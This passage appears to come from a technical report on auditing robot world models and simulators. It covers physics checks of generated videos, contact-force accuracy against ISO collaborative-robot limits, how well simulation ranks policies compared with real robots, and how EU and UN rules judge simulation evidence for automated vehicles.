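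A world model that predicts more accurately isn't necessarily better for training policies. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined a network that predicts the next state of the four-legged ANYmal D as 45 numbers instead of images. Singh trained 18 copies of the published network a little further on new data. All 18 predicted the robot's motion more accurately than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed in a MuJoCo model of the robot. Singh also trained networks from scratch on data from a 200-second recording in which the robot never falls. Every policy trained in these networks fell over or stood still.

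Singh also tried a simple physical check of whether the predicted joint angles change as the predicted joint speeds imply. The check ranked some groups of networks well but didn't work as an alarm during a run. The study covers one robot walking on flat ground, with no hardware tests, and Singh built the MuJoCo model by hand.

### Gemini Robotics policies in a Veo simulator

Google DeepMind has tested its robot policies in its own video model. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the Veo 2 video generator on recordings of robots. The resulting model takes the current images from four cameras and a sequence of future robot poses, and generates what the cameras would see.

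The researchers compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box. They ran each of 80 combinations of scene and instruction in the video model for 8 seconds and had people judge success. They then compared the results with real runs that started from the same scenes. The whole project used more than 1,600 real trials. The video model ranked the policies accurately, but the policies' success rates were lower in the video model than in the real runs.

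They also tested unfamiliar conditions by editing the starting image, for example to add a coloured cloth or a plush toy, and then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that new objects to pick up would lower the success rate most, followed by new backgrounds, and that extra toys on the table would lower it least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. If the comparison has only one point for each of the four kinds of change, two unrelated sets of numbers would correlate at least that strongly, positively or negatively, about 14% of the time. The correct ranking is also little help in estimating how often a robot fails, because the ranking and the correlation would both be perfect even if every predicted success rate were half the real one.

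Choromanski and colleagues used the video model to search for dangerous behaviour. They generated scenes that combined a hazard with an ambiguous instruction, and ran the policy in them. In one scene, the instruction was to grab a red block quickly, and the gripper touched a person's hand on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. When the researchers rebuilt both scenes with props, the real robot did the same things.

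This is a good use of a video model, because a real test can confirm each hazard the model finds. The researchers claim that the system can discover potential vulnerabilities without hardware, and they recommend combining it with careful, small tests on real robots. They don't report how many hazards it missed or how many predicted hazards didn't occur on the real robot, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. The video also can't show how hard the gripper pressed on the hand.

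The researchers say the model has trouble with contact, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling another. They also call the 8-second limit a problem, since many household tasks take a minute or more and errors can build up.

### Failed grasps that turn into successes

The Veo model underestimated success, but other video models overestimate it. *ProWorld* (2026) calls a common cause "interaction hallucination", in which the gripper misses the object but the next images show the object rising with it. This may happen because robot datasets contain many successful demonstrations and few failures. *ProWorld* adds simulated failures to the training data, and its predicted success rates correlated with real ones at 0.95 across three policies and four tasks.

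*DreamTrue* (2026) measured the error on 240 runs of four policies. With an ordinary video model, the predicted success rate was off by 12.9 percentage points on average, and the fitted line implies that a policy that never succeeded would score about 9%. Further training reduced the average error to 7.1 points. But the outcomes treated as correct came from RoboTwin, the suite in which a false contact threw the can out of its basket. A video model that matched RoboTwin perfectly would reproduce any such false contacts.

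The HF-WM model has the highest agreement with real robots in these studies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compares its predictions with 90 real sessions for each of six policies and reports a correlation of 0.983. The model received the first image and the policy's whole sequence of actions. These actions probably came from the real session, in which case they reveal part of the outcome. For example, a robot that misses a cup usually reaches for it again, so a second reach suggests that the first one failed. In Choromanski and colleagues' tests, the policies had to react to the generated images, so their actions did not reveal what had happened in a real session.

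The judge is another source of error. HF-WM relies on GPT-5 to decide whether each video shows a success. *RoboWorld* (2026) found that its own automated judge was more lenient than people and sometimes gave a high score to a video in which the scene had barely changed. A lenient judge raises the score, as does a video model that shows grasps succeeding when they would fail.

Ma and colleagues had people score the videos instead. They collected 324,000 short generated segments from a public competition and chained them into complete episodes of about 20 to 30 segments each, or roughly 11,000 to 16,000 episodes. A video that looked realistic but ended with the wrong outcome got a low score. The researchers conclude that following the robot's actions accurately over a long run matters more than realistic images. Many of them work for GigaAI, which developed the model they recommend.

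These correlations don't establish whether a model would be reliable for a new policy. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misjudge a policy that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the model. Selecting policies by their scores in the model makes such misjudgments more likely.

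### Measuring gravity in a generated video

An auditor can measure some physical quantities from a video alone. The auditor first finds an object in every frame. If the object's real size is known and it stays at the same distance from the camera, its size in pixels gives the scale for converting its path from pixels to metres. The frame rate gives the time between positions, so the auditor can calculate speeds and accelerations.

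In *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used this method on six video models and compared the results with real experiments. They designed 22 families of experiments, from a cube sliding down a slope to a cloth flung through the air, and recorded about 1,560 trials with a motion-capture system accurate to less than a millimetre. They also measured the objects' masses, friction and stiffness.

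Two of their measures separate different kinds of mistake. The dynamic error is the average gap between the force that the motion requires and the force known to act:

$$\text{DE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lvert m\,\ddot x_t - f_t \rvert$$

The first measure resembles the residual force used for simulated people, and it requires the mass $m$ and the force $f_t$ to be known. The second measure checks only the form of the motion. An object that starts from rest with constant acceleration covers a distance proportional to the square of the time, so a plot of distance against time squared should be a straight line. The researchers fit a line, add a curved term and calculate how much the fit improves. A large improvement means the acceleration wasn't constant.

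A video can pass the test of form even when its physics is badly wrong. Cosmos3-Super produced the straightest line for a falling ball, but the ball accelerated at only 0.088 m/s², less than 1% of gravity. At that rate, a ball takes 3.4 seconds to fall half a metre instead of 0.3. The table shows the closest result from the ten combinations of model and prompt that the researchers tested, so most results were worse.

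| Quantity | Real value | Closest video model |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of a sliding wooden cube | 2.58 m/s² | 2.06 m/s² |
| Acceleration of a sliding plastic cube | 2.57 m/s² | 0.75 m/s² |
| Acceleration of a sliding metal cube | 2.67 m/s² | 0.43 m/s² |
| Acceleration of a falling ball | 9.81 m/s² | 1.84 m/s² |
| Period of a pendulum | 1.06 s | 1.83 s |
| Share of momentum passed on in a Newton's cradle | about 1 | 0.76 |

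Slow motion alone doesn't explain Seedance 2.0's errors, because no single change of playback speed would correct both. Its falling ball, the best result on that test, matched a real fall played 2.3 times too slowly, but its pendulum was about 3 times too slow.

The dynamic error can also understate a model's physical errors. Genie 3, an interactive world model from Google DeepMind, scored 0.00 with all three cubes on a turntable, but its falling ball accelerated very slightly upwards. The dynamic error can be low just because the object is light or little is happening, since the measure is in newtons and doesn't adjust for either.

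A cup that slips off a 75 cm high table hits the floor after 0.39 seconds. With an acceleration of 1.84 m/s², it would take 0.90 seconds, so a policy would have more than twice as long to catch it. GAUGE doesn't show whether the Veo simulator gives policies the same advantage, because five of its six models generate video from an image and a text prompt, and none of the tests involved a robot's actions. Developers of robot simulators could run the same drop test on their own models.

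Wang and colleagues also ran three physics engines on 14 of the experiments, using measured material properties but otherwise default settings. They divided each engine's error by the typical variation between repeated real trials. For a cube on a turntable, Isaac Sim's error was 0.17 times that variation. For a bouncing ball, the best engine's error was almost 16 times the variation, and for a flung cloth the errors ranged from 8.5 times in Genesis to 128 times in Isaac Sim. In a long simulation of a pendulum that should have conserved energy, Isaac Sim lost 3.4% of it and Genesis gained 4.1%. Physics engines therefore aren't a perfect reference either, but their pendulum errors were only a few percent, and the researchers could read the states directly from the program.

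### Better images of broken mechanisms

Gu and Yan chose mechanical linkages because the rods can't stretch and the joints can't come apart, so many wrong motions are easy to recognise. Their main test set has 36 linkages driven by a motor. A model sees three frames and predicts about the next three seconds. With three operating conditions and three training runs, that makes 324 forecasts for each model. Gu and Yan check every forecast against six criteria:

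| Criterion | What it checks | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | Rods keep their length and joints stay together | 1 mm |
| Velocity | The linkage allows the predicted velocities | 0.01 m/s |
| Acceleration | The linkage allows the predicted accelerations | 0.1 m/s² |
| Torque | The motor's torque explains the motion | 0.25 N·m |
| Energy | The work-energy residual stays small | 0.05 J |
| Tracking | The joints follow the correct path | 1 cm |

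A model called CON, which represents a scene as a set of linked oscillators, predicted images with about 37% less error than repeating the last frame. However, none of its 324 forecasts met the closure target. At the higher of two resolutions, its predicted joint positions were typically off by 13 cm.

Image error is a poor measure here because it averages over every pixel, so a blurred rod spread across all the likely positions can score better than a sharp rod in slightly the wrong place. In a separate test with KeyCLD, the average of all the training images had about half the error of the model's forecasts, although it doesn't show the linkage in any particular position. LingBot-VA, the policy from the can episode, also generates video, and the researchers trained it briefly on two more complex machines. On one, a platform on six extending legs, its error over the whole image fell by 12.6%,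 but its error in the moving parts rose by 4.0%.

KeyCLD's equations include the rods but preserve whatever lengths they have at the start. When the model reads the starting positions from images, it gets those lengths wrong, and the error persists. The versions that Gu and Yan trained on exact positions and velocities avoid this problem but, as described earlier, never met the energy target.

Even the better of these versions, trained with RK4, had an average energy error of 2.9 joules, which is 58 times the target and enough to lift a 1 kg object by 30 cm. Part of this error may arise because KeyCLD has no friction. Gu and Yan showed this absence by reversing the direction of motion while keeping the pose and torque the same. Real friction would also have reversed, changing the acceleration, but KeyCLD's acceleration stayed exactly the same.

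The energy check also missed some bad forecasts. In six clips of a Delta robot, a machine with three arms that move a small platform, the reconstructed mechanism stood still. Its energy error was zero because nothing moved, but its torque error was 12 N·m, compared with a target of 0.75.

### Telling a bad video from a bad measurement

Calculating forces from images magnifies small measurement errors. If the measured position of a joint jitters by 1 mm either way between frames at 30 frames per second, the calculated acceleration can be wrong by 3.6 m/s², or 36 times Gu and Yan's target. A large energy residual may therefore come from the measurement instead of the video model.

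To separate measurement error from errors in the generated video, they pass the correct video through the same steps. A neural network, which they call a reader, finds the joints in each image, and they calculate torques and energies from its output. Any residual in the correct video must come from the measurement. In this study the correct videos are renderings of MuJoCo runs, so the true positions are known exactly. For a world model of a real robot, an auditor would use camera footage and would need motion capture or joint sensors to get the true positions.

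At the higher resolution, the reader located joints in the correct video to within about 0.3 mm, compared with errors of about 200 mm in the forecasts. After the researchers fitted the positions to the known linkage, the energy residual was 0.057 joules for the correct video, 1.5 joules for CON and 10.8 joules for KeyCLD. The forecasts were clearly wrong, but measurement error alone produced an average residual slightly above the 0.05-joule target, so this method couldn't certify that a very good forecast met the target.

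The reader was too inaccurate to judge even the geometry of the machine on six legs. The correct video had an average closure error of 2.4 mm, more than twice the target, so even a perfect forecast would have failed.

A reader may also do worse on generated images because they are blurrier. Gu and Yan tested this by blurring correct low-resolution images and reducing their contrast. The reader's average error was 2.7 mm, still far too small to explain the errors in the forecasts.

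### Why a video can't show how much energy an arm has

Even a perfect measurement of motion leaves the energy unknown. Leaving out the forces that hold the rods together, KeyCLD's equation of motion is

$$M\ddot x = -\nabla V(x) + B(x)\,u$$

where $M$ is the masses, $V$ the potential energy, $u$ the motor command and $B$ the strength with which the command acts. As noted earlier, multiplying $M$, $V$ and $B$ by the same number $k$ leaves the acceleration $\ddot x$ unchanged but makes the energy $k$ times as large. A 2 kg gripper and a 20 kg gripper with motors ten times as strong could therefore produce identical videos.

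Some energy checks still work because the mass cancels. SimuGuard, for example, compares an object's speed with the speed it could have gained by falling. An auditor could use this check to catch the thrown can in a video if the frames were close enough together. When two objects collide, though, the auditor needs at least the ratio of their masses. To calculate joules or newtons, the auditor also needs the actual mass of one of the objects or a known force.

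Measuring how an object accelerates under a known force can reveal its mass. Gu and Yan hold a linkage in a fixed pose at zero speed, change the motor torque slightly in both directions and divide the change in torque by the change in acceleration, which gives the inertia. In a related test with exact positions and known torques, they recovered the masses of the parts to about one part in a million. When they applied the torque test to KeyCLD, its linkages typically responded as if their inertia were 75 times too large after Euler training and 117 times too large after RK4 training. RK4 training made the predicted motion much more accurate, but the linkages still responded far too weakly to torque.

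The same test isn't possible in the Veo simulator, because its input is a sequence of robot poses instead of torques. The model also has no explicit motor limits. If a policy outputs a pose that the motors couldn't reach in time, only the model's training on recordings makes it less likely to show the arm there.

An AI system can write a physics program instead of generating the video directly, which keeps forces available for checking. *WorldSolver* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 168 simulation tasks. Each program had to export quantities such as velocities and contact forces, so the researchers could check laws such as momentum conservation over the whole run, including between the 20 frames used for visual scoring. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 48.7 out of 100, so the approach isn't yet reliable.

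A simulator can also use a video model only for the images. OmniDreams generates the camera views for a driving simulator called AlpaSim, and AlpaSim computes the traffic and physics. An auditor can then check the vehicle's motion in the usual way. The images still need a separate check, because if they show a clear road where the physics has a car, the policy may drive into it.

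## Predicting contact forces on a person from simulation

Unlike a video model, a physics engine can calculate how hard a gripper presses on a person's hand. A manufacturer could use that number to claim that its robot arm never hits anyone with more than the permitted force. The claim holds only if the simulated force matches the real one. Neither a balanced energy account nor realistic motion guarantees that match.

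### The permitted force

In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published limits for such contacts in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. The limits apply to robots that share a workspace with people and rely on limited power and force for safety. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, explains that these robots usually have no safety fence, so they can touch people.

The specification limits pressure as well as force, and the limits depend on the part of the body. Pressure is force divided by area, so 100 newtons through a 20 cm² pad produces 5 newtons per square centimetre, but through a half-square-centimetre corner it produces 200. The limits also depend on whether the robot hits a body part that can move away or clamps it in place. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a safety test for simulated robots, cites limits for a brief hit that are twice those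 for clamping.

The Robot Report and IBF Solutions both report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, absorbed the specification's content. InMotion's *Cobot Safety* page adds that the limits are now in Part 2, which covers what the company installing the robot has to verify. But ISO's (2025) page for ISO 10218-2:2025 still describes ISO/TS 15066 as a complement to the standard, so a manufacturer should state which document and edition its limit comes from. The scope given there also appears to exclude places open to the public or to non-working adults, so meeting the standard in a factory doesn't show that a robot is safe in a home.

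### Peak force in a simple impact

Suppose the arm acts at the point of contact like a mass $m$ moving at speed $v$. The person's hand rests against a wall and acts like a spring of stiffness $k$. If nothing absorbs energy and the motors add none, the arm stops when the spring has stored all its kinetic energy:

$$\tfrac12 m v^2 = \tfrac12 k x_{\max}^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x_{\max} = v\sqrt{m/k}, \qquad F_{\max} = k\,x_{\max} = v\sqrt{mk}$$

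The table compares a 5 kg mass hitting at 0.5 m/s in reality and in a simulator. The real contact stiffness is 75,000 N/m, and the simulated contact is ten times too soft.

| | Real contact | Simulated contact |
|---|---|---|
| Peak force | 306 N | 97 N |
| Deepest compression | 4.1 mm | 12.9 mm |
| Duration | 26 ms | 81 ms |
| Energy stored at the peak | 0.625 J | 0.625 J |
| Change in the arm's momentum | 5 N·s | 5 N·s |

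The energy account and the momentum balance both pass, although the simulated force is less than a third of the real one. The simulated contact is softer, so it pushes less hard but for longer.

Fan and colleagues use 200 newtons as a rough stand-in for the ISO limits. The arm stays within that limit in simulation but exceeds it in reality. An engineer who used the simulation to choose a maximum speed would allow 1.03 m/s, at which the real arm would hit with 632 newtons.

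The force depends on the square root of the stiffness, so a 20% error in stiffness changes the force by only about 10%. The stiffness of a simulated contact can be off by much more, since users often choose it for speed or stability. Abuelsamen points out that how deeply simulated bodies overlap depends on this choice rather than on the engine. An auditor can estimate the simulated stiffness by dividing the logged force by the overlap at its deepest point, then compare the result with the measured stiffness of the body part.

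The peak force also depends on the person's surroundings. If a 0.6 kg hand hangs free instead of resting against a wall, it moves away when the arm hits it. The mass in the formula becomes $mM/(m+M)$, or about 0.54 kg, where $M$ is the mass of the hand. The peak force falls to 100 newtons, so an arm that passes a test in open space could still fail next to a wall.

Clamping force depends more on the robot's reaction time. While the arm keeps moving at speed $v$, the force grows by $kv$ every second. At 0.05 m/s, a 20-millisecond delay adds 75 newtons at the real stiffness and 7.5 newtons in the softer simulation.

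### Simulated impacts compared with real ones

Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, compared Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet with recordings of 550 tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table and 22 jumps by the two-legged robot Cassie.

For the cube, the researchers started each simulation from the recorded position and velocity and measured how far the simulated cube strayed from the real path. A search program then adjusted each engine's friction, contact stiffness and damping to minimize the average error.

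| Engine | Position error, share of cube width | Rotation error | Fitted friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5% | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 14.9% | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1% | 21.7° | 0.22 |

Average position errors of 1.4 to 2.5 cm are small for a tumbling cube, but the friction coefficient that fit best in Bullet was twice the 0.18 the researchers had measured by tilting the table. The fitted friction was probably compensating for some other error in the contact model.

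The engines generally failed to reproduce how the cube bounced. In Drake and Bullet it bounced too little, and sometimes it slid when the real cube had tipped onto another face. In MuJoCo it bounced more but also sank deeper into the table, and the contacts lasted longer, with lower peak forces. The researchers could correct this for single tosses, but no setting improved MuJoCo's average error. All three engines did badly on certain tosses, often when an edge or corner scraped the table.

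For Cassie, the researchers replayed the measured motor torques in simulation and compared 50 milliseconds around each landing. Drake and MuJoCo both matched the vertical speed of the robot's pelvis closely. But when Cassie landed on the back of its feet, the simulated robot twisted too much with every contact setting. A likely reason is that both engines applied the contact force at single points, which can't resist twisting as a patch of rubber can. A point also has no area, so these simulations couldn't have tested a limit on pressure.

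The Cassie comparison left out Bullet because Bullet had no built-in way to include the inertia of the motors and gearboxes. That inertia also affects how hard an arm hits. A rotor with an inertia of 0.00005 kg·m² behind a 100:1 gearbox adds 0.5 kg·m² at the joint, because gearing multiplies inertia by the square of the ratio. Half a metre from the joint, this acts like an extra 2 kg. If the 5 kg in the earlier example includes those 2 kg and the simulator leaves them out, the predicted force drops from 306 to 237 newtons.

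Acosta and colleagues found that a wide range of contact settings reproduced the motion about equally well, and concluded that users don't need to identify them in detail. But settings that reproduce the motion equally well can predict very different forces. If the cube lands flat at 1 m/s, the formula without damping gives a peak force of 63 newtons at Drake's fitted stiffness of 10,800 N/m and 192 newtons at 100,000 N/m, the highest value in the search. If both values reproduce the tosses equally well, we can't tell from the recordings which force is right. The researchers didn't measure contact forces.

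A simulator tuned to one measured force may still be wrong for another load. MuJoCo's contact stiffness is set per kilogram, so doubling the mass that hits a person roughly doubles the simulated force. With a fixed stiffness, as in the simple formula, the force rises by only 41%.

Newer work also validates motion more often than force. *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) tested a model that predicts a robot's velocity after an impact from its velocity before. Vibrations made each real impact slightly different, so the researchers judged the prediction by how much the controller had to correct the robot afterwards. Their model treats the impact as instantaneous, so it has no peak force to compare with a limit. In 2026 experiments, Wang and colleagues found large errors for a bouncing ball, which suggests that elastic impacts are still difficult. Jammot and Özdil did compare the forces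 from simulated people with force-plate measurements, and found that accurate motion doesn't guarantee accurate forces.

The manufacturer could test this directly by having the robot hit a force sensor behind a spring and padding that imitate the body part, then repeating the hit in the simulator and comparing the forces. The comparison should include several speeds, postures and loads, because a simulator fitted to one impact could get the others wrong.

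### How well simulation ranks policies

Developers of simulated benchmarks more often claim that policies rank in roughly the same order in simulation as on real robots. SIMPLER (Li et al., 2024) is an early simulated benchmark designed to match real results, and later studies still use one of its measures of agreement.

The studies mainly report three measures. The Pearson correlation is 1 when the simulated and real scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. The Spearman correlation compares only the order of the scores. Both ignore a constant gap between simulation and reality, as long as it affects every policy equally. The third measure, mean maximum rank violation, comes from SIMPLER. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) explains that it weights each ranking mistake by the difference between the two policies' real scores:

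$$\text{MMRV} = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf 1\big[\text{simulation orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}\big]$$

Here $R_i$ is the real score of policy $i$. Ranking two policies in the wrong order matters little if they succeed in 60% and 61% of real runs, but a lot if they succeed in 20% and 90%. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports this measure alongside the Pearson correlation, because a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the policies are ranked correctly.

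Some simulated evaluations agree closely with tests on real robots. *RoboWorld* reports a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with a leaderboard of eight policies on real robots. Its test took about 100 hours on one GPU, and the agreement improved with more trials. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91 for four policies on three tasks, with simulated success rates close to the real ones.

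Developers can also use simulation to decide when to stop training. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), one policy for packing a toy did best after 5,000 training steps and was much worse by 7,000, both in simulation and on the robot. The simulator usually showed the right trend even when its success rates were inaccurate.

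Defenders of simulation can reasonably argue that it doesn't have to be perfect for this purpose. An error that makes a task harder for every policy largely cancels out when the policies are compared. A laboratory with 50 candidate policies can discard most of them in simulation and use its limited robot time to test the best few.

Simulated and real results agree less when the tasks differ. *RoboDojo* lists average scores for ten policies on its simulated and real tasks, and those scores give a Spearman correlation of about 0.58. InternVLA-A1 came eighth of the ten in simulation but second on real robots. *RoboDojo* describes the two rankings as only partially aligned and cautions that the tasks weren't designed as matched pairs. Zhou and colleagues' correlation was higher, at 0.81, on the tasks that exist in both forms.

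Small samples make some of this evidence hard to judge. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared simulated and real results for one task and three policies. Two policies succeeded in both settings and the third failed in both, which is encouraging but could easily be luck. *H2RBench* (2026) has only four methods per task, so its developers pooled 16 combinations of method and task. Pooling reduces the noise, but it can produce a high correlation because some tasks are harder than others in both simulation and reality. A simulator could reproduce those differences in difficulty and still rank the methods wrongly within each task.

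### A correct ranking with the wrong forces

Suppose three otherwise identical arms hit someone at different speeds. The simulator again models the contact as ten times too soft.

| Speed at impact | Real peak force | Simulated peak force |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 306 N | 97 N |
| 0.4 m/s | 245 N | 77 N |
| 0.3 m/s | 184 N | 58 N |

The Pearson and Spearman correlations are both exactly 1, and the rank violation is zero. Yet all three arms stay within a 200-newton limit in simulation, while two of them exceed it in reality.

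A measure of bias would reveal the problem. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates policies for a surgical robot in a video model, reports the average difference between simulated and real success rates separately from their correlation. The same measure gives −167 newtons for the forces of the three arms. But calculating it requires the real forces, which studies of task success don't usually measure. RoboWorld's video model ranks policies well without computing contact forces, so a good ranking can't be evidence that a simulator's forces are right.

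Accident rates are also hard to estimate because accidents are rare. RoboDojo ran 180 real trials for each policy, which is enough to distinguish a policy that succeeds 12.8% of the time from one that never succeeds. If a policy had no accidents in 180 independent trials, its true accident rate could still be as high as 1.7%, at 95% confidence. In a workplace, the rate also depends on how often people reach into the robot's path, which a benchmark without people doesn't measure.

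Task scores can hide dangerous behaviour too, because they measure only how well a policy does the tasks. In RoboDojo's simulation, the policies DM0 and Spirit v1.5 both scored below 0.5 out of 100. On the real robot, DM0 often moved so erratically that someone had to watch it closely or intervene.

A simulator can predict the right success rate while getting most individual failures wrong. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80 of 100 scenes both in simulation and in reality, but fails in a different 20 each time. The rates match, but the simulation doesn't show which scenes the real robot fails in. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) warns that pairs of simulated and real runs from the same starting position often agree poorly. To reduce the noise, the researchers simulated each scene from 20 starting positions within a 2 cm square and averaged the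 results. Paired runs can help correct a simulated success rate, but extra simulated runs add less when the agreement is weaker. The same approach could correct a simulated force only if the real runs included force measurements.

### Successful runs that break a safety rule

Fan and colleagues' SafeVLA-Bench checks whether a policy breaks safety rules while it completes a task. It covers vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The researchers ran 18 policies on LIBERO and nine on the kitchen tasks of RoboCasa-365, then checked the recordings for violations.

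On LIBERO, 15 of the 18 policies had average success rates above 90%, yet these 15 broke at least one rule in 18 to 28% of their runs. On RoboCasa-365, between 38 and 56% of each policy's successful runs broke a rule. The most successful policy there, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, completed 81.9% of its runs but ranked sixth of nine for safety.

Violations occurred in 58% of failed runs and 22% of successful ones. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), which also scores safety separately from success, similarly found that weaker models failed more dangerously.

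Some of SafeVLA-Bench's eight rules depend much more on simulated contact force than others:

| Rule | Role of simulated contact force |
|---|---|
| Arm pushes furniture with less than 200 N | Measured directly |
| Held object pushes furniture with less than 200 N | Measured directly |
| No recorded contact reaches 200 N | Measured directly |
| Other objects move less than 5 mm | Affects the motion |
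| Held object tilts less than 15° | Affects the motion |
| Held object slips less than 2 cm | Affects the grip |
| Joint torque stays below 87 N·m | Affects how hard the motors work |
| Arm doesn't touch itself | Only contact detection matters |

The 200-newton rule for any contact was broken in 12% of LIBERO runs and 40% of RoboCasa-365 runs. The overall safety scores therefore depend heavily on simulated force. Fan and colleagues showed this by changing the force limit and rescoring the same recordings:

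| Force limit | LIBERO runs that broke no rule | RoboCasa-365 runs that broke no rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 N | 60.9% | 26.3% |
| 200 N | 78.1% | 49.1% |
| 500 N | 87.0% | 76.8% |

The table also shows how an error in the simulated forces could change the results. If every simulated force were half the real one, the 100-newton row would give the correct result for a 200-newton limit, and the share of safe RoboCasa-365 runs would be 26% instead of 49%. In the simple impact formula, simulating the contact as four times too soft halves the force, even if the robot's motion is exactly right.

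The safety ranking can change as well. With the limit at 500 newtons, the policy that had ranked safest no longer ranked first alone in any of the five groups of tasks. A uniform error in force keeps the peak forces in the same order but changes how many runs exceed the limit, and this can change the ranking because some policies have more runs near the limit than others.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that MuJoCo smooths out brief, high peaks and that the size of a peak depends partly on the physics engine. The simulated force can also be too high, as in the false 412-newton contact that Zhou and colleagues found in LIBERO. Ignoring violations that last only one control step (50 milliseconds) removes 64% of LIBERO's force violations. This filter may discard some false spikes, but it could also discard real impacts, since the 306-newton hit in the earlier example lasts only 26 milliseconds.

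The 200-newton rule also doesn't measure injuries, because the scenes contain no people and a push against a cabinet may be harmless or even necessary. In one RoboCasa-365 task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke a rule, so the task may require contact that the rules forbid.

The rules about motion are more useful when the forces are in doubt. Fan and colleagues trained the policy π0.5 to prefer safe successes over unsafe ones, which raised its share of safe runs on one group of LIBERO tasks from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%. In the main test on those tasks, the policy had moved other objects too far in 23.5% of runs and exceeded the force limit in 1.0%. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from the policy disturbing fewer objects, which a camera could confirm on a real robot.

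The researchers also ran a small test on a real arm, using video to check two kinds of rule. They found violations in 4 of 26 successful runs, so successful runs can be unsafe on real hardware too. The video doesn't validate the simulated forces, and the researchers list calibrated force sensors as a next step.

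## How regulators judge simulation evidence for automated vehicles

A manufacturer can't collect enough evidence about fatal car crashes just by driving, whereas it can repeat a test in which a robot arm hits a force sensor as often as it likes. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres on the roads where an automated car will operate. To show with 95% confidence that the automated car has a fatal crash rate no higher than that, the manufacturer would need about 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash. A hundred cars averaging 40 km/h around the clock would take more than eight years to cover that distance. After every software update, someone would also have to decide whether the earlier kilometres still count.

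Simulation can test rare events without the uneventful driving between them. If another car cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 kilometres, 10,000 simulated cut-ins cover as many as 100 million kilometres of driving would. Regulators therefore accept simulation as part of the evidence, provided the manufacturer can show that the simulator is accurate enough for the purpose.

### What EU law asks of a simulator

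In the EU, a manufacturer needs official permission, called type approval, to sell a type of vehicle. The main rules for automated driving are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). They apply to vehicles that drive themselves within a predefined area, along a fixed route between two hubs, or in a car park. The European Commission has since amended the regulation, including the annex on testing, so a manufacturer should check the 2022 text against the current version, dated 24 March 2026.

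The manufacturer has to show that the system doesn't increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A system therefore can't make up for dangerous behaviour at junctions by driving well on motorways.

The regulation lists physical tests for approval. In one, the vehicle follows a car that brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more. In another, the car ahead swerves and reveals a pedestrian standing in the lane. The approval authority also checks how the vehicle behaves in real traffic. Manufacturers may add simulation, especially for scenarios that are difficult to stage, but it can't replace the listed physical tests.

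A separate part of the regulation sets out how a manufacturer shows that its simulation toolchain, the set of programs it uses together, is credible:

| Topic | What the manufacturer has to provide |
|---|---|
| Documentation | A "simulation handbook", stored copies of every version used for certification, and a way to trace each result to its version and setup |
| Scope of use | The validation scenarios with their limits, and the simulator's assumptions and known limitations |
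| Verification | Tests for faults in the code, estimates of numerical errors, and a search for inputs that cause unstable or unrealistic behaviour |
| Validation | Comparisons with real measurements for the vehicle, sensor and environment models, separately or together |
| Uncertainty | An estimate of how errors in the inputs, parameters and model structure affect the results, with safety margins where needed |

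These requirements address several problems from the earlier cases. A record of the exact software version would have shown that RoboTwin ran the release of PhysX with the faulty constant. The regulation also requires that models with random elements be able to repeat a run exactly. Zhou and colleagues needed this ability to test whether a thrown can had caused a failure.

The rules on simulation don't mention energy accounting, but they permit it. Manufacturers must run consistency checks whenever the data allow it, and the simulator's output must make such checks possible, perhaps by including redundant information. Logged forces and speeds are redundant in this sense because each constrains the other.

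The regulation sets no numerical threshold for accuracy. The manufacturer chooses how to compare simulation with reality, sets its own threshold and justifies it. This flexibility is reasonable, since an error of 20 centimetres matters more in a parking space than on an empty motorway. But it also makes the outcome depend on how well the authority can judge the justification. The authority must assess the documents, but it doesn't have to run physical tests of the complete toolchain.

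The most demanding requirement is that the manufacturer choose enough validation scenarios that the toolchain "will perform in the same manner" in scenarios not used for validation. A finite set of scenarios can make this plausible but cannot guarantee it.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

A regulation with a wider reach, draft UN Regulation No. 185 on the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems, is likely to enter into force on 30 January 2027. The United Nations (2026) formally notified countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted after six months, and enter into force the same day, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement object. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party that prepared the rules, also gave January 2027 in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. The official notice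 rules out the earlier date in UN News (2026), which reported in June that entry into force was about a month away.

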